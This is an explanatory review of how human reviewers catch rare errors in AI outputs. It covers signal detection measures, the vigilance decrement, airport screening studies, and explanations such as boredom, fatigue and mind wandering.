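# How human reviewers detect rare errors in AI outputs, and whether task switching helps

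## What reviewers of AI output do, and how detection is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produced before anyone relies on it. The reviewer reads, for example, a code change or a draft medical report and either accepts it or flags it as wrong. Most outputs of a good system are correct, so the reviewer is mostly looking for a few errors among many sound items, which people tend to do poorly. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s and have found that detection gets worse as a session goes on (the vigilance decrement) and that observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). People also come to check a machine less when it is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency. One remedy that seems easy to apply is a task switch, in which the reviewer does something else for a while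 and then returns. Whether it helps depends on why the reviewer is missing errors, and a count of missed errors is not enough to determine that.

### Two review jobs

A software developer who works with a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself) spends much of the day reviewing. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of these developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer described reading the diff, a listing of the lines the agent added and removed, file by file, checking the overall shape first, then the areas that matter most, then the small things. Another reads and approves every line because colleagues will expect an explanation of how the code works. If the reviewer finds a fault and tells the agent to fix it, the whole change needs another reading,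 since the agent may have altered other places. Developers also found code they had not written harder to judge, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Some let the agent run with little scrutiny when building prototypes and demonstrations.

For the second case, reviewing text, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report about a patient. Such a report might describe a finding that is not on the scan, or omit one that is. It can read well despite either error, so the radiologist has to check it against the images. An omission is also hard to notice from the text alone because there is no incorrect sentence to find. Gaube and colleagues define error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour of the system and deciding whether to override it. According to them, its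 success depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer's intervention has any effect.

### How common human review is

Human review is common in deployed systems, though the available figures are rough. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That figure is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's staff found in manual checks that it sometimes reported a human where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

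Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default, but many users turn this off as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

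A survey of practitioners who build these systems gives similar results. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of deployed agents execute fewer than ten steps before a human has to intervene, and 47% fewer than five. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 74% of the survey's 306 practitioners depend primarily on human evaluation. Human evaluation may include testing a system as a whole as well as checking each output, so this figure doesn't show that people review 74% of outputs.

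*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from companies' voluntary reports, that staff at the companies developing the most capable models review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week, and people read about 50 of those after further automated filtering and summarising. If the filtering works, errors are more common among these 50 than among the millions of transcripts they were drawn from. The reviewer's attention should depend on the error rate in the transcripts they read, not the rate across all agent activity.

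### Hits, misses and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of items that are targets. In AI review, a target is an output that contains an error, so if 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the prevalence is 1%. A hit is a wrong output that the reviewer flags, a miss is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags. The hit and miss rates are shares of the wrong outputs, while the false alarm rate is a share of the correct outputs. In this example, the hit and miss rates are therefore out of 10, and the false alarm rate is out of 990.

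Overall accuracy is nearly useless for measuring detection when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, a reviewer who accepts them all unread is right 99% of the time and misses every error. Approval rates have the same problem. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from that without knowing how many of the prompts should have been refused.

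### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may have a low hit rate because they cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, or because they can but flag only the most blatant cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates these two causes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a target. In AI review, one can think of this evidence as how wrong the output seems after reading. The amount varies from item to item because some errors are hard to spot and some correct outputs look odd. On a graph, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one further to the right for wrong ones.

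Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. At d′ = 0, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an output. It is measured by c, the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, a negative c means the reviewer flags readily, and zero means no bias either way. Reviewers become more reluctant to flag when errors are rare, which is a large part of why rare errors are hard to catch.

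When both curves have the same width, the two rates follow from d′ and c, as Lages (2024), in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, shows:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies to the left of x. For example, Φ(0) is one half, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The formulas place zero midway between the two peaks, so the curve for wrong outputs peaks at d′/2 and the curve for correct outputs peaks at −d′/2. The reviewer flags whatever lies to the right of c. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the share of the wrong-output curve to the right of c equals the share of the standard curve to the left of d′/2 − c, which is Φ(d′/2 − c). Replacing d′/2 with −d′/2 gives the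 false alarm rate, Φ(−d′/2 − c).

Researchers usually estimate d′ and c from the observed hit and false alarm rates. They convert each rate with z, the inverse of Φ. Then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, with d′ = 2 and c = 0. The hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%, so the reviewer catches about 8 of the 10 errors. The false alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16%, so the reviewer also flags about 157 of the 990 correct outputs. That makes about 165 flags, of which only about one in twenty marks a real error. The review still lowers the error rate from 1% among all outputs to about 0.2% among those the reviewer accepts. The table compares this reviewer with three others who check the same 1,000 outputs.

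| d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct outputs flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 157 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 9.3 | 305 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 6.9 | 66 |
| 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 6.9 | 305 |

The reviewers in the last two rows catch the same number of errors for different reasons. The one with d′ = 2 is merely cautious, and could return to a hit rate of 84% by flagging more outputs, which would add about 90 false alarms. The one with d′ = 1 has trouble distinguishing errors from correct outputs, and would have to flag half of all correct outputs to reach 84%. A break that restores attention might help this reviewer, while an instruction to be less cautious would mostly produce more flags. Studies that report only hit rates cannot distinguish between these two reviewers. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review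 of research on sustained attention, notes that the field relies too much on hit rates and reaction times.

### Where the measures mislead

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and researchers can't test it with a plain accept-or-flag task. If the widths differ, d′ changes whenever the reviewer's criterion does, even if the reviewer discriminates equally well. This may be a problem in AI review because errors probably range from obvious to nearly invisible, which would make their curve wider than the one for correct outputs. Some researchers prefer A′, a measure of sensitivity that makes no assumption about the shape of the curves. It typically ranges from 0.5 (no discrimination) to 1 (perfect discrimination).

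Very low false alarm rates also make it hard to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Researchers tell the two apart by the false alarm rate, which should rise with a loss of sensitivity and fall with a stricter criterion. But if observers make almost no false alarms to begin with, the rate can hardly fall further. *Beyond detection rate* treats this floor effect as a major limitation of classic vigilance experiments.

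Observers may also stop looking. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, point out that someone who looks away or daydreams for part of a session produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. A reviewer who approves a change without opening the files would produce much the same pattern.

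Detection is harder to measure when errors are rare. If a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 10 errors and a reviewer's true hit rate is 84%, chance alone typically changes the number caught by about one (the standard deviation is about 1.2), so a single batch is weak evidence of the reviewer's ability. Outside an experiment, nobody knows what the reviewer missed. A manager can address this by adding planted errors, which are known faults, to the outputs and checking whether the reviewer catches them. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI companies, based on how often staff override deliberately planted flawed proposals.

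### How AI review differs from a laboratory vigil

In a classic vigilance task, the observer watches a dull display for a long time and reports an occasional brief event. Klein and Feltmate describe early experiments of this kind. In one, Broadbent and Gregory showed a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked observers to pick out the slightly brighter ones, which came between one and about three and a half times a minute (roughly 6% to 20% of all flashes). Another team showed a row of six disks every two seconds, and one disk was a little larger than the rest in 2% to 36% of the rows. One early vigil lasted 40 to 50 minutes.

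Reviewing a diff or a report differs from the laboratory task in several ways. The item stays on the screen, so a lapse of a second or two delays the reviewer but need not make them miss the target. Reviewers also often set their own pace. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Declining attention may therefore show up as slower work or skimming, whereas a laboratory observer would simply miss the flash. Laboratory observers also know exactly what a target looks like, whereas an AI error can take a form the reviewer has never seen.

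Above all, finding the error may take reasoning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure. A reviewer would have to connect two distant passages, which takes more than alertness. An AI model annotated the runs, with high confidence in only 38 of the 95, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people must also supervise agents while they work. The developers in the Microsoft interviews rarely did so.

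Laboratory measures of detection carry over to AI review well enough, since they need only an accept-or-flag decision and knowledge of which items were wrong. The size and timing of laboratory effects do not necessarily carry over. A decline that depends on targets vanishing within a second may shrink when reviewers can look again, but bored reviewers who set their own pace can also start reading faster, which the fixed pace of a vigilance task does not allow. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists sustained attention to a stream of data that is "nearly all fine" as a problem to study. The laboratory findings seem most likely to apply to jobs such as approving an agent's permission prompts, where the items are short and numerous and most need only a glance, and less likely to apply to a developer who reads every line.

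## How detection changes over a session

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. He designed a laboratory version of their task, the Mackworth Clock Test, and published the results in 1948. For two hours, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three early laboratories that show detection rates falling over time, with about 30 targets an hour to find.

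Most later experiments produced a similar curve, but its timing depends heavily on the task. In the Continuous Temporal Expectancy Task, observers watch a series of images and try to detect the targets, the 10% that stay on screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800. *Beyond detection rate* points out that detection on this task declines within three minutes. Observers may also slow down. In one vigil of 40 to 50 minutes, they took longer and longer to respond to the targets they did detect. The smooth curve is a group average that individual observers rarely follow, so a manager cannot use it to predict when a particular reviewer will start to miss errors.

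### Task features that steepen the decline

By the 1970s, researchers were asking which tasks reduce observers' sensitivity (d′) and which only make them more reluctant to respond. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 new studies in 1977 and found that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion for responding. Sensitivity fell less often, and by about 20% where the drop was statistically significant.

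Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity (d′) falls only when items arrive quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Psychologists call tasks that require this comparison successive. In simultaneous tasks, everything the observer needs for the decision is present at once. Parasuraman's listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute (the event rate) for three 15-minute blocks, and about one sound in 15 was a target. In the simultaneous version, the target was a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive version, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. Hit rates and false alarm rates fell in all four combinations of speed and task, but d′ fell only in the fast successive one.

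*Meta-analysis of the sensitivity decrement in vigilance* (See, Howe, Warm and Dember, 1995) found a much more widespread loss of sensitivity across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. The effect size for each condition was the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the session, divided by a measure of the unexplained variation in the scores. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, and the average effect size was 0.71. Because this figure is relative to the variation in the scores, it does not convert directly into a number of missed targets.

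The table gives the average effect size that Klein and Feltmate report for each type of task, with the number of conditions in brackets. These numbers add up to 136, not 138. In a sensory task, the target is a physical change, such as a brighter light. A cognitive task uses letters, digits or other symbols.

| Type of task | Loss at a low event rate | Loss at a high event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, simultaneous | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
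| Sensory, successive | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Cognitive, simultaneous | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Cognitive, successive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Slow simultaneous tasks had the largest average loss, although Parasuraman's rule predicts none for them, but that average comes from only seven conditions. Event rate still mattered for some tasks. In a regression on the same data, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest in successive sensory tasks, and to about 0.5 in simultaneous tasks with symbols. In the other two kinds of task, a faster rate slightly reduced the predicted loss. Checking AI-written text is a cognitive task, and it is successive if the reviewer compares the text with requirements held in memory. Only eight of the conditions resemble that kind of checking.

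Memory load may matter mainly because it slows people down. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (2018), Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues showed 57 students 1,200 pairs of coloured letters over 40 minutes. Forty of the pairs (3.3%) were targets. In the simultaneous version, a pair was a target if its letters or colours differed. In the successive version, students had to remember that a red "p" with a blue "d" was the target. The researchers first adjusted how long the letters stayed visible so that both versions were equally hard for each student. Detection then declined about equally in both. The decline was steeper in the successive version only when the researchers counted answers given after a deadline as misses. Eye tracking showed growing delays between looking at one letter and the next, and between looking at the second letter and responding. A reviewer without a deadline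 could compensate for such delays by taking longer over each item.

Sensitivity also declines faster when signals are weak. For example, observers looking for a zero rapidly lose sensitivity when the digits are blurred. But sensitivity can decline even when signals are easy to detect. In a 1963 experiment with a continuously moving clock hand, d′ fell in both easy and hard versions of the task. Making a task harder doesn't always hurt performance, which improved when experimenters made targets more varied in appearance, possibly because the task became more engaging.

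Uncertainty about when a target will appear matters most if the target is brief. In a 1971 summary of the field, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that sensitivity declines when items come quickly or brief signals arrive at unexpected moments. When signals are brief but events are slow, observers instead become stricter about reporting a signal, and when signals stay in view, detection does not decline. There is less evidence on uncertainty about where to look. Parasuraman found that watching several sources instead of one did not affect whether sensitivity fell. A reviewer of AI output rarely knows where in a document an error might be, but the document stays on the screen, so detection should not decline if Broadbent was right.

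### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

A hit rate can fall during a session because observers lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion, or have lapses of attention. Lapses can resemble a stricter criterion, since an observer who fails to respond also makes fewer false alarms. For example, an observer with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false alarm rate who lapses on a tenth of all items drops to about 76% and 14%.

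There is plenty of evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion as a session goes on. In the 1969 experiment with rows of six disks, hits and false alarms both tended to fall over the session, while sensitivity (d′) did not change. The criterion rose more when targets were rarer, which suggests that reviewers looking for very rare errors may be especially likely to become stricter about what they report.

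The evidence for a loss of sensitivity is more doubtful. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016), in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*, argued that much of it is an artefact of very low false alarm rates. Suppose an observer has a constant d′ of 4 and the criterion c moves from 1 to 1.5 during the session. The hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, and the true false alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. In a block of 200 non-targets, the observer will usually make no false alarms, whether the block comes early or late in the session. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, researchers substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm in 200 (0.25%). The calculated d′ then drops from 3.8 to 3.3, even though the observer's sensitivity has not changed.

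Thomson and colleagues also had people read a series of words and respond to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, all the non-targets named common objects. For the other, some non-targets were lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers counted all responses, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity over the session. People confused lures with targets often enough to give a measurable false alarm rate, and when the researchers compared only these two types of word, they still found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity.

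Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed both the theory and the method of this work. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and note that the title of Thomson's paper limits its claim to "modern" tasks, meaning short and often easy ones. The claim therefore does not cover older experiments with plenty of false alarms, such as the 1963 clock study, in which d′ did fall. Switching from d′ to A′ does not solve the problem, because a change of criterion alone made A′ fall in simulations.

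McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric curves reveal three mechanisms of vigilance decrement*, varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often observers reported a target at each strength. A loss of sensitivity makes this curve shallower, and a stricter criterion shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses lower its ceiling because a distracted observer misses even obvious targets. Among 99 young adults, all three changes appeared between the first and last blocks of the session. When other researchers applied the method to existing data from 553 people, they found a stricter criterion and more lapses but no clear change in sensitivity.

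Later modelling has mostly produced similar results. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, by McCarley and Yamani, compared the first and last four minutes of an online task. It found decisive evidence of a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* applied a related model, in which observers either judge the item or lapse and guess, to a cognitive monitoring task. Over time, observers lapsed more often and were less likely to guess that a target was present. Their judgements while attentive became slightly less noisy, which partly offset the lapses, so the effect on observed responses was modest.

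Two 2026 reports also favour a change of criterion over a loss of sensitivity. One is a paper by McCarley and colleagues that Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite in *Advances in vigilance research*. The other is a conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. Sensitivity may still fall in some tasks, and Klein and Feltmate consider ruling this out entirely unwarranted. But a stricter criterion and lapses are the better-supported explanations for a falling hit rate.

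In AI review, planting obvious errors could help distinguish reviewers who have only become stricter about what they flag from those whose attention has lapsed. The first group should still flag these errors, while the second will sometimes miss them.

### Airport screeners and the 20-minute limit

European rules allow airport security screeners to inspect X-ray images of cabin baggage for up to 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a 10-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) conclude, after speaking to an airport security expert, that the limit probably came from vigilance experiments. They report that it did not come from research on X-ray inspection.

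Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested longer sessions in a simulation. According to Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), 71 professional screeners each completed two one-hour sessions, three to five weeks apart. In one session, 12.5% of the images contained a gun, a knife or a bomb, and in the other, half did. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while the other worked for the full hour without a break.

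Sensitivity, measured with a relative of d′ that allows the two evidence curves to have different widths, did not fall in either group and rose slightly between the first and second 20 minutes. At 12.5% prevalence, screeners adopted a stricter criterion after the first 20 minutes and their false alarm rate fell, while at 50% they became more willing to flag. Both criteria then stabilized. A stricter criterion normally lowers the hit rate, and the test for whether the hit rate changed differently at the two prevalences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). A small loss of hits in the low-prevalence session therefore remains possible. Breaks did not affect detection, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

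Buser and colleagues then ran a field study at an international airport. For four months, 22 screeners could inspect bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to sessions of about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. To measure detection, the researchers used threat image projection, in which the system adds pictures of weapons and other threats to the X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. These planted threats appeared in about 2% of the images. The two groups performed almost identically:

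| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when screeners inspected images at a low or average rate and fell when they worked at a high rate. The study's model implies that, at one standard deviation above the average rate, each additional standard deviation of time on task cut the odds of detecting a threat by about 19%. Only 15% of images were inspected at that rate or higher. At all rates, screeners also became a little faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Some of the searched bags contained a forbidden item, such as a bottle of water, so the study could not measure false alarms or determine whether screeners lost sensitivity or became more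 reluctant to flag bags.

Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier field study, Meuter and Lacherez (2016), which examined sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate was stable at low load, but when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Buser's thesis reports a drop of only two percentage points in the same study, so the size of the late decline is uncertain.

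The field results support sessions longer than 20 minutes but are weaker evidence for a full hour. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and the average session in the longer group lasted only 34.7 minutes, so the hit rates late in a session come disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. Fifteen of these screeners answered a survey. On average, they found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes and considered 32 minutes ideal. They reported no more distress than the control group. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes, starting with other airports that have remote screening rooms. Screeners also differed far more from one another than they changed over a session, so a single limit will suit some much better than others.

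### Practice, motivation and pace

Airport screeners had years of practice, while many laboratory observers are students who have just learned the task. Practice can improve detection and teaches people how often to expect a target. A newcomer who expects too many will report targets readily at first and then become stricter, which looks like a decline. Gartenberg's students, for instance, trained with targets on 25% of trials before a main session with 3.3%. Screeners adjust too. In the 2020 simulation, their criterion took about 20 minutes to settle, even though the researchers had told them the prevalence in advance.

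Motivation is another difference, since a missed weapon at an airport could lead to deaths, while a missed double jump has no consequences. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a study in which sensitivity did not decline among mammogram readers, whose work also has high stakes. But high stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because the screeners in the simulation maintained their performance even though they faced no real danger.

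Feedback may help more than knowing that the work is important. Mackworth found that telling observers how they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a similar benefit in an 18-minute task. With feedback, d′ fell by 0.40 standard deviations instead of 1.09, and the hit rate stayed steady. The planted threats gave the airport screeners such feedback throughout their work. Reviewers of AI output seldom get any, because a missed error may not be found for weeks, if ever.

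Self-pacing seems the most promising explanation for the stable hit rates. Screeners can look again at a difficult bag, within a 20-second limit in the field study, and observers tend to do better when they control the pace. The fall in hits at high load fits this explanation if a long queue forces screeners to hurry. However, Buser and colleagues measured load as images inspected per minute, so a screener who rushed for any other reason would also have counted as heavily loaded.

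People who set their own pace can also spend less time on each item. Laboratory observers usually respond more slowly as a session goes on, but the screeners became faster, and at high load they missed more. A team could check whether reviewers of AI output also speed up by recording review time relative to output length, and could compare the share of planted errors they catch early and late in the session.

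## Boredom, fatigue and the competing explanations of the decline

A reviewer whose attention lapses late in a session might need a rest, more interesting work or a better reason to keep looking, depending on the cause. Psychologists have proposed at least five explanations for such lapses, and none fits all the evidence. Experiments with rewards count against the simplest explanation, that observers miss targets because they have used up their attention.

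### Boredom, fatigue and sleepiness

Someone who feels tired of a task may be bored, mentally fatigued or sleepy. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something to engage with when the current task isn't interesting. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025), Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues had students rate their interest in a task and their motivation to do well on it from 1 to 9. A bored person may be fully alert and can become engaged as soon as something interesting comes along.

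Mental fatigue builds up during mental work and makes people less able or less willing to continue. It is hard to separate from the vigilance decrement. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites a definition of mental fatigue as a decrease in vigilance that worsens with time on a tedious but demanding task. Fatigue defined this way cannot explain the decline, since both terms describe the same thing. Questionnaires offer a separate measure. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which people fill in before and after a task, covers alertness, mood, motivation, concentration and worries, and yields scores for task engagement, distress and worry. Some researchers also distinguish active fatigue, which comes from a task that demands too much, from passive fatigue, which comes from one that demands too little and is close to boredom.

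Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep, which depends mainly on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day. Researchers measure it with rating scales, such as the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or infer it from the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, in which a person presses a key as fast as possible to stop a counter that appears at random intervals. The test requires no decisions, so slow and irregular responses indicate low alertness. Sleep loss steepens the vigilance decrement, especially in demanding tasks. Sleepiness is distinct from inattention, however. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which sleepiness and mind wandering contributed separately to errors. Sleep would probably help a reviewer who slept badly more than a change of task would.

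### Too much effort or too little stimulation

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman, William Helton and others developed the resource-depletion account, according to which watching for rare targets is hard work that uses up a limited pool of mental resources faster than they can recover. The observer then has fewer resources for each new item and misses more targets. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that these are executive resources, which direct attention and process information for the task, and that the account does not depend on a general loss of willpower. They also expect steeper declines in tasks that burden working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds.

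Declines tend to be larger when the task is more demanding, which fits this account, but the evidence on memory is mixed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites one study in which a memory load worsened the decline only when it involved the same sense as the vigilance task, and another that found no effect even then. In Fraulini's description of the account, depletion also lowers sensitivity, but the evidence for that is doubtful.

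Nobody has established what the resource is. One proposal is that active neurons run low on glucose, but studies have found that low blood sugar does not impair sustained attention. A possible reply is that brain cells called astrocytes store glycogen, a reserve that the brain can convert to fuel when a person considers the task worth the effort. This would explain why people can recover without resting. It also makes the account harder to refute, because researchers could attribute any decline to low fuel and any recovery to the reserve.

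Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in 1997. In their mindlessness account, a repetitive task gives the observer too little to do. The mental system that keeps behaviour directed at a goal gradually disengages, and the observer starts responding by routine, even to a rare target. They designed the Sustained Attention to Response Task to encourage such routine responding. In it, people press a key for every ordinary item and hold back when a target appears. People who reported being absent-minded in everyday life did worse on this task. In a traditional vigil, however, another team found that absent-minded people detected as many targets as others but rated the task as more mentally demanding.

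*A review of visual sustained attention* groups goal habituation with mindlessness as an explanation based on underload. Goal habituation holds that a goal fades when it stays active without interruption, much as people stop noticing a constant sensation such as the pressure of their clothes. The observer is then less focused on what to look for. Briefly setting the goal aside and taking it up again should restore it, and neither the effort of the task nor the length of the interruption should matter much.

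Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested whether a vigil feels effortful. Sixty-four students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, an image appeared for a fifth of a second, showing a large dot with a smaller dot on either side. In the 5% of images that were targets, one of the small dots was too far from the centre. Half of the students pressed a key only for targets, as in a traditional vigil. The other half pressed it for every image except targets, as in Robertson's task. If withholding a response encourages mindlessness, the second group should have found the work less taxing.

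Detection fell in both groups, but more in the traditional vigil. Both groups rated their workload near the upper end of a 100-point scale, with almost identical averages. A separate group of students, who sorted playing cards, rated theirs near the lower end. Both vigils also left people more distressed and less engaged than a comparison sample, and thoughts about how well they were doing increased during the session. Grier and colleagues concluded that vigilance takes effort and that the decline does not come from mindlessness.

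The workload ratings make it unlikely that people find a vigil easy, but they are weaker evidence for depletion. The card sorters worked for only four minutes, so the comparison mixes the type of task with its length. The students rated workload only once, at the end, so their ratings cannot show whether those who worked harder declined faster. The ratings may also reflect the effort of continuing to watch something dull, and boredom would explain the low engagement scores just as well.

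People can also feel worse without performing worse, as the airport screeners who worked without breaks did. *Mental effort and discomfort* describes a working-memory task in which people's effort ratings tended to fall over time while their discomfort rose. Only discomfort predicted whether they were willing to do the task again. A manager who asks reviewers how hard the work feels may therefore learn more about whether they will want to continue than about how many errors they are missing.

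Overload and underload may both contribute to the decline. In one experiment, detection declined when mental load was low and when it was high, but held steady at an intermediate level. A later experiment did not find the same pattern. Even if the pattern is real, a manager could not use either result to tell in advance which load is intermediate for a given reviewer.

### Mind wandering and the control of attention

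In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) tried to reconcile the two sides. They propose that the total amount of attention stays constant during a session but less of it goes to the task. In their account, mind wandering, or thinking about something other than the task, is the mind's default state and uses the same attention as the task. Executive control keeps attention on the task. As this control weakens over time, more attention goes to unrelated thoughts, and errors appear once the task gets less than it requires. An easy task may leave enough attention for the mind to wander without causing errors, so the link between mind wandering and errors should depend on how demanding the task is.

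Schwartzman and colleagues measured mind wandering and accuracy in 310 students during a ten-minute online task. The students pressed a key for every digit except 3, which made up about 5% of the digits. The task paused fifteen times for them to rate how far their attention had strayed, from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task). Between the first and last thirds of the session, sensitivity (A′) fell by about 7% and the average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. Students with a larger rise in mind wandering also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48). Even at the end, most students reported being close to fully on-task. Those with more interest and motivation showed a smaller rise in mind wandering, but not a reliably smaller drop in accuracy.

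Martínez-Pérez and colleagues found that mind wandering and the decline in accuracy could change separately. Their 78 students did a similar task for about 18 minutes. Targets made up 22% of the digits in one version and 11% in the other, which the researchers treated as more demanding. Some students also received a weak electric current over the left front of the brain. The version of the task affected how accuracy changed over the session but not mind wandering, while the current affected mind wandering but not the decline. The size of a student's decline was also unrelated to how often their mind wandered.

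These results conflict less than they seem to, because Schwartzman and colleagues compared the change in accuracy with the change in mind wandering, while Martínez-Pérez and colleagues compared it with the overall rate of mind wandering. Someone whose mind wanders constantly from the start can have a high rate and no decline in accuracy. The two versions of the task also differed in how common targets were, so the effect of "demand" may partly be an effect of prevalence. Still, if mind wandering were the main cause of the decline, a treatment that changed one should have changed the other.

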